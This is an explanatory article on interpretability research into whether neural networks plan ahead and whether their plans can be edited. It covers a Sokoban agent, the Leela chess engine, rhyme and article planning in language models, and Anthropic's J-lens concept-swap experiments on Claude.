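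The competition between plans also follows a slightly different rule from the reward. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for each step, so it should prefer short routes. The researchers put two unfinished plans in the agent's memory, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7, each two squares short of completion. The agent chose the longer route. When the longer plan had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The network favours the plan it completes first, which is usually the shorter one because plans grow a square at a time. The researchers used their knowledge of how the network plans to change its choice, without changing the planning process or the goal.

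But none of these edits gave the agent a new goal. They changed how it got boxes onto targets, and it kept trying to get them there. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped enforcing a bad plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. This is good evidence that the agent's planning process persists through interference, but it also means that writing in a plan is a poor substitute for changing the agent's goal.

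The closest attempt at changing the agent's goal was the edit to which target it would fill next, which succeeded in under 5 per cent of cases. Changing the goal might still be possible, because the probe for the next target was the least accurate in the table, and the agent may never use such a concept, since its routes grow from all the targets at once. A more direct test would use the eight channels that mainly mark the targets' positions, erasing a target there and writing one in on an empty square, to see whether routes grow from the new square and whether the agent pushes a box to it. Even if this worked, it would only move the target, as in the maze. Getting the agent to keep boxes away from targets would probably require changing the weights that build the routes.

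### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine whose network can suggest a move after a single pass over the board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network computes later moves during that pass. They chose tactical puzzles with only one good line of play, where the right first move is hard to find without looking ahead. When they patched activations at different squares of the board, patching the squares where pieces would land later in the line had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. The network therefore represents future moves and uses them to choose its current move.

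Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play at a time and did not test whether Leela compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that Leela does consider alternatives, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies a lot from one position to another. None of these studies changed Leela's goal. The patches disturbed its calculation of how to win, so they provide evidence about whether Leela has a search to retarget, but they don't test whether anyone could retarget it.

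*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later study of Leela, repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles where the network forgets the correct solution, to see whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. It concludes that learned priors about which moves tend to be good can override look-ahead. This supports Rohin Shah's suspicion that search plays a minor role compared with trained habits, at least in some positions. If developers retargeted the look-ahead in such a network but left the priors unchanged, the network could work out the right move for the new goal and still play the move that suited the old goal.

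## Planned words in rhymes and short sentences

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, because a language model writes one token at a time.

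The model computes activations at a line break, as it does at every other token. Features for the sound of "it" at the end of the first line activated features for the two candidate words at the line break. The features for these words later made the model more likely to write "rabbit". The "rabbit" features also activated features that are usually active before a comparison, which made the model more likely to write "like" earlier in the line.

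When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer compares the hunger to a rabbit. Suppressing the same features while boosting a feature for "green" changed the last word when done at the line break, but had no effect on it when done at other tokens. A later experiment on Claude changed the end of a line from "coming fight" to "morning light".

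The researchers then picked 25 random poems and set either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, whether or not it rhymed. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about moonlight, setting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Other lines fitted their endings less well, such as one about a chatbot "who tried to be helpful and green". In one poem the "rabbit" edit produced "a timid hare", so it seems to have set the idea of the animal as much as the word. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

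A model can write a good rhyme without planning it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that both pointed to "habit" ahead of time and, when suppressed, changed the words leading up to it. Some features tracked sounds, others tracked compulsion, as in "had to grab", and the features for "habit" mattered only just before the last word. The model seems to have written a line about a carrot and then picked a last word that suited both the sound and the theme. However, the test could miss a plan that affects only words later in the line, because suppressing the feature also had to change the next token.

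### Predicting a later word is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning, which is planning that happens in a model's activations without appearing in its text. The model's features for a planned word must cause that word later (forward planning) and shape the words before it (backward planning). In the two carrot poems, Claude's features for "rabbit" did both, while Gemma's features for "habit" did neither ahead of time.

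Both conditions are about causes, so a probe's ability to predict later output isn't enough to meet them. Hanna and Ameisen describe a hypothetical model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, but the model needs no plan to produce it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports results that may not show planning either. When models wrote out their reasoning, the correct token was among a probe's top five predictions more than half of the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. Probes could predict further ahead only in tasks where the reasoning follows a regular pattern, and such text is also the easiest to predict without a plan.

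Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a looser standard in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained small networks to predict properties of a whole response from the model's activations on the prompt. These properties included the response's length, the animal in a story and the final answer to a multiple-choice question. The predictions were better than chance, and those for length and animal improved with model size within each model family. Dong and colleagues concluded that models plan part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt.

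Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment, giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for a second sentence with a new animal. On Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, a probe predicted which of four animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect). Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the plan was stored there, the swap should have made the other animal appear. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in every model they tested, and the original animal usually stayed.

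The words before each animal weren't specific to it either. In "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", the words before "fox" would suit a cat just as well. However, the intervention changed only one token, so the model could still use the rest of the prompt and might have arrived at the same animal again from there.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Short sentences allow a cleaner test, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and checked whether Qwen-3 models continued with "a" or "an". The correct article was "a" for 353 descriptions and "an" for 105. A model that always chose "a" would be right most of the time, so a more informative measure is recall for "an", the share of those 105 descriptions for which the model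 chose "an".

| Qwen-3 model | Recall for "a" | Recall for "an" | Planning features active in "an" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | above 80% | none, always chose "a" | seldom any |
| 4B and 8B | above 80% | in between, rising with size | many more when right than when wrong |
| 14B | above 80% | above 80% | many, whether right or wrong |

In the 14B model, features for "accountant" are already active at the word "is". They activate other features that promote "an", and the model writes "an accountant". Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either raised the planned word's probability or responded to that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most.

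They then tested whether the models used these features. They set a model's planning features to zero where it had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. In the "an" sentences, zeroing the features made the correct article less likely and amplifying them made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither edit had much effect in the "a" sentences, probably because a model can choose its default article without a plan. As a control, they multiplied the same number of randomly chosen active features by five, which didn't improve performance.

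The models rely to a large extent on intermediate features, such as the ones that promote "an", to act on a planned word. The edits could also have worked without these features if the direction for "accountant" happened to resemble the one for "an", because boosting it would then raise the probability of "an" directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while holding all the model's other features fixed, so that the planning features could still affect the output directly but could no longer activate other features. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying by five now did harm as often as it helped.

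Another objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would involve no planning. Hanna and Ameisen replied that models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" before a count of animals, and that a model is much less likely to treat "is 1 dog left" as a single unit.

The same features were less useful outside this task. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted them in the middle of unrelated children's stories, models often produced the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. Setting a word as a target can therefore produce the word without the words that should lead up to it. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, recall for the less common "la" never exceeded 60 per cent, and the models had few planning features to edit. Chinese nouns take measure words, which work like "head" in "four head of cattle". In a test with ten sentences,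 replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another produced the expected measure word in about 20 per cent of cases in the weakest model and 52 per cent in the best.

Nainani and colleagues found similar dependencies in computer code. In one problem, Gemma-2-2B had to write code that sorts a list of pairs by the second item in each. It wrote a comma after the list's name, which makes sense only if a sorting rule comes next. The rule it then wrote used the number 1 to pick out the second item. A feature pointing to that 1 was active before the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. On other problems the model improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

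### Rhyming in Qwen-3

A rhyming couplet requires a plan that covers a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen had the 32B version of Qwen-3 write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then asked smaller versions to complete the couplets. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. Including pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", raises the figure to about 80 per cent.

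The larger models usually arrived at these rhymes differently from Claude. They began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end, features that mark an approaching line ending became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. The model picked up the sound it had to match there, such as the "-ayed" in "stayed", and then wrote "laid". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the line-ending features early in the second line, most models produced a rhyme more than two words too soon. When the researchers suppressed these features, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20 per cent of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

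Hanna and Ameisen next tried to replace one rhyme with another. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for its sound by −3 and those for a different sound, taken from another couplet, by 7. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is a substantial effect given that even the 14B model rhymed only 60 per cent of the time without steering. This is evidence of forward planning, because an edit at the end of one line changed the word at the end of the next.

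The edit also changed the words in between, by more than random variation would. To test whether the new words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from each steered line and from the original line, then had the model complete both while still steering it toward the new rhyme. If the new words had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after the steered lines than after the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both.

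When Hanna and Ameisen turned the steering off, the models still completed the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. They completed the original lines with it almost every time, but this comparison is biased because the researchers had selected couplets that the models originally rhymed correctly. Overall, steering changed the lines but did not make them much better suited to their new endings. This is consistent with a model that mostly looks up its rhyme near the end of a line, when few words are left to prepare for it.

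Some couplets showed planning over a shorter distance, with a feature for "night" sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in fragments of children's stories, and the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the best case, only about 10 per cent of the outputs were coherent, contained the chosen word and led up to it.

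### Rhyming in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the Plan?*, where they described implicit planning as a universal mechanism. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Llama 3 families.

Their method doesn't need transcoders. For each of ten rhymes, they collected 85 first lines and averaged the model's activations at one token near the end of the line. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they added this vector at that token:

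s = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

They tried steering at different layers and at two positions, the last word of the first line and the line break, and kept the combination that worked best for each model and pair of rhymes. In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one. The exceptions were two of the models that were worst at rhyming.

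The words leading up to the rhyme often changed as well. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it toward "-ight", the line became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To measure preparation, Maar and colleagues removed the last word of each second line and had the model fill the gap without seeing the first line. Any preference for a rhyme therefore had to come from the second line itself. In every model, the new last word belonged to the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. For steered lines, the new word belonged to the rhyme the researchers had steered toward at close to the same rate. The first line and its subject were the same with and without steering, which helps rule out the explanation that a line about birds leads to "sing" merely because of its subject.

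The researchers also steered models' answers to questions. Steering a model from a noun such as "eye" toward one such as "heart" made it use "an" less and "a" more. This happened in all 23 models, but steering produced the noun itself much less reliably when the question strongly suggested another answer.

A smaller test asked Gemma-3-27B how many keys remain if there were 7 and 4 were lost. Steering the model toward questions whose answer is 1 made it write "is" in 93 per cent of its replies and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers wrote "is" for the model instead of steering it, it never answered "1", so the steering must have influenced the number as well as the verb. The effect was unusually strong for this question. Across the whole set of test questions, steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 only about 9 per cent of the time.

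### How the two rhyming tests differ

| | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | five Qwen-3 models, up to 14B | 23 models from four families, up to 32B |
| What they edited | features for the sound of the rhyme | average difference between two rhymes |
| First line visible when the model refills the last word | yes | no |
| Evidence of preparation | new rhyme more likely after the steered line than after the original | intended rhyme more likely than chance |

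Maar and colleagues' test can detect weaker preparation than Hanna and Ameisen's. In one of Maar and colleagues' couplets, the first line ends in "brick" and steering changes the second line's ending from "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain". Even without the first line, "sun and" strongly suggests "rain", so the test would detect that preparation. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model is also steered toward the new rhyme while it fills the gap. This steering favors the rhyme regardless of the line's words, and can hide a small contribution from them.

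The two results are therefore compatible. A second line can contain enough hints to make its rhyme more likely than chance, even if the model wrote most of it without regard to the ending. Maar and colleagues' closer analysis of Gemma-2-9B supports this reading. Two attention heads, the units that move information between positions, accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four couplets, and they usually mattered only toward the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen's short phrases, such as "in the night", could produce the same result.

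"Universal" is a strong word for what the 23 models did. They beat chance, which shows that some preparation is common, but not that models regularly compose a whole line around its last word. Hanna and Ameisen's negative result is also limited, because their rule for identifying rhyme features missed many of them, and the larger models' results leaned toward planning. Running both tests on the same lines from the same models would show how much disagreement remains.

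The models in both studies also seem to plan a sound more readily than a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to make Gemma models end a line with "light" instead of "night", or the reverse. Their edits changed the chosen word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in the 9B model and 50 in the 27B model. Claude's "rabbit" and "green", however, were specific words, and "green" often appeared where it didn't rhyme.

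### Where the model reads the rhyme from

Editing the activations at the last word of the first line gives weaker evidence of a plan than editing those at the line break. If an experimenter replaces the activations at "fright" with those for "fear", the model may proceed as if the line had ended in "fear", and even a model that improvises its rhymes would then rhyme with "fear". Both rhyming studies count this kind of control as forward planning, but the model may only be remembering what it has to rhyme with.

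Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and more clearly in the larger models of each family. The researchers then copied activations from a couplet with a different rhyme into one position at a time and counted how often the second line took the other rhyme. These are the rates when they copied every layer:

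| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the line break. The other models also represented the rhyme there, but changing it had almost no effect because they kept reading the rhyme from the last word. In Gemma-3-27B, the position that controlled the rhyme shifted from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads. Copying only the rhyme information that these heads carried to the line break changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for replacing the whole activation there at the best layer. These rates come from only five pairs of prompts, and success varied widely between pairs.

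Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B, and in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. When they prevented Gemma-3-27B from attending to either the line break or the last word, it could still plan using the other. If an experimenter edits only one of these positions, an unedited copy of the rhyme at the other may therefore counteract the edit.

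Some researchers have tried to set a target much broader than a word. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 2,000 stories and labelled 23,355 events by whether they changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than predictions based on how often each type occurred overall, but they clearly outperformed predictions from the text alone only for the next event.

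Jung and colleagues then steered two of the models toward or away from events that change relationships. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the share of such events moved in the intended direction at the two highest steering strengths, but the quality of the stories declined somewhat. Gemma-4-31B, whose events were even easier to predict from its activations, showed no comparable response in a pilot with 30 stories per condition.

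## Swapping unspoken concepts in Claude to redirect inference, wording and choices

To edit a planned rhyme, researchers first had to find its representation, either with transcoders or by averaging activations over dozens of example lines. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that finds a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary without examples of the concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they used these directions to find concepts that Claude had inferred but not written and swap them for others. They ran most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

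The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems through a small shared channel. Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude has something that works like this channel, but they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

### A direction for every token

The method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to an activation in a middle layer affects what the model goes on to write. It has three steps:

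1. Take the residual stream h at some layer and position t, and compute how a tiny change to it would alter the final-layer vector at the same position and at each later one. For tiny changes the relationship is linear, so a matrix can describe it. The entry in row i and column j is the rise in the final vector's i-th number for each unit added to the j-th number of h. Mathematicians call this a Jacobian matrix.
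2. Average these matrices over positions and over about 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. Multiply J by the model's output matrix W, which turns a final-layer vector into a score for every token.

In symbols, leaving out a rescaling step:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over passages and over positions t and t′ ≥ t

scores = W J h

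Each row of WJ is a direction that corresponds to one token. Moving a middle-layer activation along the row for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later.

As a toy example, suppose activations have only two numbers and the model scores "spider" by the first number of the final vector, so the row for "spider" in W is (1, 0). Suppose also that the later layers, on average, exchange the two numbers. Then J has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the J-lens direction for "spider" is (1, 0)J = (0, 1). The lens therefore reads "spider" from the second number, which is where the middle layer represents it.

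The second step averages over many unrelated passages because a Jacobian from one passage mixes the concept's general tendency to make the model say "spider" with its effects specific to that passage, such as making "eight" more likely. Averaging keeps the general tendency and mostly removes the passage-specific effects.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Two earlier methods also turn middle-layer activations into lists of tokens. The logit lens applies W to the activation directly, as if the later layers left it unchanged. In the toy example, it would use the wrong number to detect "spider". The tuned lens corrects for the later layers, but it is trained to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three methods on a question where the model must identify Mars before it can answer "red". They number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.

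| Method | Correction for later layers | Top tokens on the Mars question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none | fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | learned by predicting the output | "red" from layer 38 onward |
| J-lens | average Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens skips the step that an experimenter would want to change. Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's invitation. Because the tuned lens is trained on predictions, it learns what usually follows when a model represents a concept, including everything the later layers will compute from it. A Jacobian describes the effect of a very slight increase in the concept, which is too small to trigger that further processing.

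Nanda also credits much of the J-lens's advantage to the later positions in the average. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" before it is clear whether the text will mention sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well come up later, so a lens based only on the next word can miss it. Directions for saying a word are also useful for reasoning. Nanda's best guess is that many parts of a network need the same concept, so it is efficient for them to share one direction, and saying the word is one of its uses.

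*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the logit lens gave possible next words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24.

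Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six kinds of problem with a known unspoken step. The J-lens found the step most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions. On those questions, removing the J-lens direction for the step disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, so its advantage doesn't come from predicting the output better.

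### The J-space

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so sums of J-lens directions can generally produce any activation. To be more selective, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that sums of only a few directions can produce, usually at most 25 and with no negative amounts. They chose 25 because, beyond that number, adding J-lens directions typically improved the match to an activation no more than adding random directions did.

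*J-Space* describes the J-space as a collection of low-dimensional cones, one for each possible choice of directions. Despite its name, it is not a vector space, because adding two of its members can give an activation that needs 50 directions and is therefore outside the J-space.

An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to that activation. This component never accounted for more than about 10 per cent of the variation in activations. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, such as whether a number is the first digit of a page range. The lens shows mostly noise in the first third of the model, and recognisable concepts from about layer 38 to layer 92. After that, it mainly shows the next word.

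### Exchanging two concepts

For a concept swap, Gurnee and colleagues put the J-lens directions of the two concepts, v₁ and v₂, into the columns of a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the coefficients c = (c₁, c₂) for which c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ is closest to h, and σ swaps c₁ and c₂.

Suppose "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is h = (4.6, 0.8, 3). The dot products give strengths of 4.6 for "spider" and 3.4 for "ant", but most of the score for "ant" comes from the overlap between the two directions. The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap and gives c = (4, 1):

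4 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.6, 0.8, 0)

Exchanging the amounts gives

1 × (1, 0, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.4, 3.2, 0)

The new activation is h′ = (3.4, 3.2, 3). The third number, which belongs to neither concept, is still 3.

Steering requires the experimenter to choose a strength, but a swap gives "ant" the strength that "spider" had. The swap also removes most of the old concept, so the two concepts don't compete. Gurnee and colleagues usually made the swap at every position in the text and over a range of layers, which makes it harder for an unedited copy of the old concept to counteract the change.

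### Premises, rhymes and translations

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, likens a concept that a model represents but doesn't use to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The experiment with the animal that spins webs tested whether the model used the concept "spider". Gurnee and colleagues first checked that "spider" appeared in the middle layers, then swapped it for "ant", which changed the answer from 8 to 6.

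After the swap, Claude wrote the number of legs an ant has rather than the word "ant", even though the direction for "ant" is built to make a model more likely to say "ant". Some later part of the network must have taken "ant" as its input and looked up that number.

The same method can change a planned word. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light," the ending became "morning light." The change from "coming" to "morning" is evidence of backward planning, because the planned word affected the word before it.

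This is a short piece of preparation, much like the phrase "in the night" that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3. Because the researchers made the swap at every position, the result doesn't show whether Claude relied on the plan at the start of the line or on a copy nearer the end. Nanda considered the evidence clear, although he and two colleagues failed to replicate the poetry tests on a weaker open model.

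In another experiment, Claude answered a Chinese prompt for the opposite of 小 ("small") with 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). Claude therefore seems to have found the opposite in a form close to English and then translated it.

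Nanda was more cautious about this conclusion. The directions for an English word and its Chinese translation are probably similar, so an edit to one may also change the other. English words might also rank higher in the lens because they are more common overall. Even so, the swap shows that an experimenter can choose a concept in one language and have the model express it in another.

### Repeating or switching a choice

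In the experiment closest to setting a strategy, Claude chose between A and B. It received a prompt with a history of its past choices, ending in A, and a statement that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. It was told to consider whether to repeat its previous choice or switch, then answer with a single letter.

The lens showed "repeat" and "continuation" at the prompt's final full stop if the outcome had made Claude happy, and "switch" and "change" if it had made Claude sad. Both versions of the prompt mentioned both strategies, so the lens was not just reflecting the prompt's wording. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the directions for the strategy in each version with those from the other. Claude's choice changed from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one.

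Nanda found this experiment particularly compelling, because there is no obvious reason for a model to represent "repeat" or "switch" at a full stop unless it works out a strategy there and later uses it to pick a letter. But the last choice was A in both versions, so switching always meant B. A further test could insert "switch" after a history that ends in B. If the model then chose A, that would rule out a direct link between the word "switch" and the letter B.

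The strategy in this experiment determines one letter of output, and the prompt supplies both options. The goals in Wentworth's proposal would have to guide many actions, including ones no prompt listed. Still, the result shows that an experimenter can set the concept of a strategy, as well as that of a fact or a word, and that the model will infer which action the strategy requires.

### Intermediate results in arithmetic

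Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly with 49. The model has to compute 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49. In the lens rankings, 21 came first from around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

They confirmed the order without using the J-lens. To replace 21 with another number, they averaged activations over many prompts in which the first result was 21 and over many in which it was the other number, then added the difference between the two averages at a single layer. This changed the answer only at around layer 71. Replacing 42 worked at around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Because a separate method found the same layers, the sequence is much less likely to be an artefact of the J-lens.

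On Sonnet 4.5, they swapped individual concepts in the same calculation:

| Swap | Answer it implies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top answer |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 7 for another number | depends on the number | implied answer became much more likely, but 49 stayed on top |
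| 4 or 17 for another number | depends on the number | almost no effect |

The researchers inserted 63 in both of the first two rows, but the answers differed because the remaining steps differed. As in the test with the edited running state, this is strong evidence that the model computes from the swapped numbers.

The third row shows that an experimenter can change an operation as well as a number. Claude seems to combine "multiply" and "2" into the single concept "doubled" before applying it. In the last row, editing the J-lens directions for 4 and 17 doesn't change the sum, because Claude seems to do the addition outside the J-space, even though the result, 21, appears there.

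### How often the swap works

Gurnee and colleagues tested how reliable such swaps are on 50 factual prompts that each require one unspoken step, like the one about the spider. They replaced the unspoken concept with a random one from the same category and counted the swap as a success only if the model's top answer became the correct one for the new concept.

| Model | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
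| Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Opus 4.5 | 70% |

These rates are high, since an edit that merely disrupted the model would rarely produce the right answer for a randomly chosen concept. J-lens directions also succeeded substantially more often than those from the logit lens or the tuned lens in all three models. Still, nearly a third of the swaps failed even in the two better models, and the method failed much more often on other kinds of fact, such as relations between small numbers.

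All 50 unspoken concepts were single tokens, which suits the J-lens. A word like "photosynthesis" takes several tokens, so the lens can show only its first piece, "phot". In a separate test with 112 pairs of concepts, about half of them longer than one token, J-lens swaps were much less successful for longer concepts.

To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues developed a second method, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages and corrected for what the passages for all words have in common. Swaps using the resulting directions worked about equally well for short and long concepts. For example, when a prompt asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the answer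 from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth", the first pieces of the two names, did not change the answer to "German".

The template lens also has drawbacks. It requires a list of words in advance and a few hundred runs of the model for each word. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer in early layers and misses the intermediate steps.

### Testing whether the swap carries in the answer

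A swap might instead succeed because the direction for "spider" contains a little of the direction for "8", and the direction for "ant" a little of the direction for "6". Swapping the animals would then also swap the answers, without the model having to look up how many legs each animal has.

Nanda describes a related possibility with the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A model might represent "Paris" as general Frenchness plus the idea of a capital. It could compute both parts at once and add them, without first identifying France and then recalling its capital. Swapping "France" for another country would replace the Frenchness and therefore change the city.

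Both explanations predict that swapping the unspoken concept will work at about the same depth as swapping the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the concept (such as "spider" for "ant") or the answer (such as "8" for "6") at different ranges of layers, and looked at the cases in which Sonnet 4.5's answer changed as intended. Swapping the concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. In the layers between, swapping the concept had a much larger effect than swapping the answer, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

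Nanda accepted this as evidence against both explanations. But the figure is a median, so it doesn't rule them out for every prompt. In some prompts he examined on the open model, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unspoken concept, perhaps because pairs such as France and Paris are related in the way he describes.

### Which part of a concept's representation matters

The J-space accounts for a small share of each activation, so most of a concept's representation could lie outside it and produce most of the concept's effect. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each unspoken concept without the J-lens. For China, they averaged the activations over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts.

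They split this vector into a part made of up to 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance. They then swapped each part separately, for example exchanging the J-space part for China with the one for France, on 90 prompts:

| What they swapped | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
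| J-space part of the concept | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space strengths held at their original values | 6% |

The J-space part did as well as the ordinary swap, while the much larger remainder did less than half as well. The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly through the J-space. If the remainder for France replaces the one for China, later layers can detect France and write it into the J-space, which the model then uses to answer. Holding the J-space at its original values prevents this.

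Some of the difference between 61 and 28 per cent may arise because Gurnee and colleagues chose J-lens directions for their effect on output, which naturally gives them more influence than other directions of the same size. Holding the J-space fixed also keeps the original concept at full strength there, so it can outweigh a change to the remainder. The drop to 6 per cent therefore doesn't prove that the remainder has no direct effect on the answer, but it does show that changing most of a concept's representation can have very little effect if the J-space still holds the old concept.

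## When the model ignores the swapped concept

Many J-space swaps leave Claude's answer unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues tested how many different facts one swap can redirect, using four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, with four prompts for each category. The country prompts included "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". The researchers made the same swap regardless of which fact the prompt was about. When they replaced France with China, Claude answered with China's capital, language and continent.

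Four concepts make 12 ordered pairs, so the 16 prompts gave 192 trials. The answer for the new concept ranked first in 76 of them, or 40 per cent. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between number words never worked. The other 34 successes came from months and, less often, animals.

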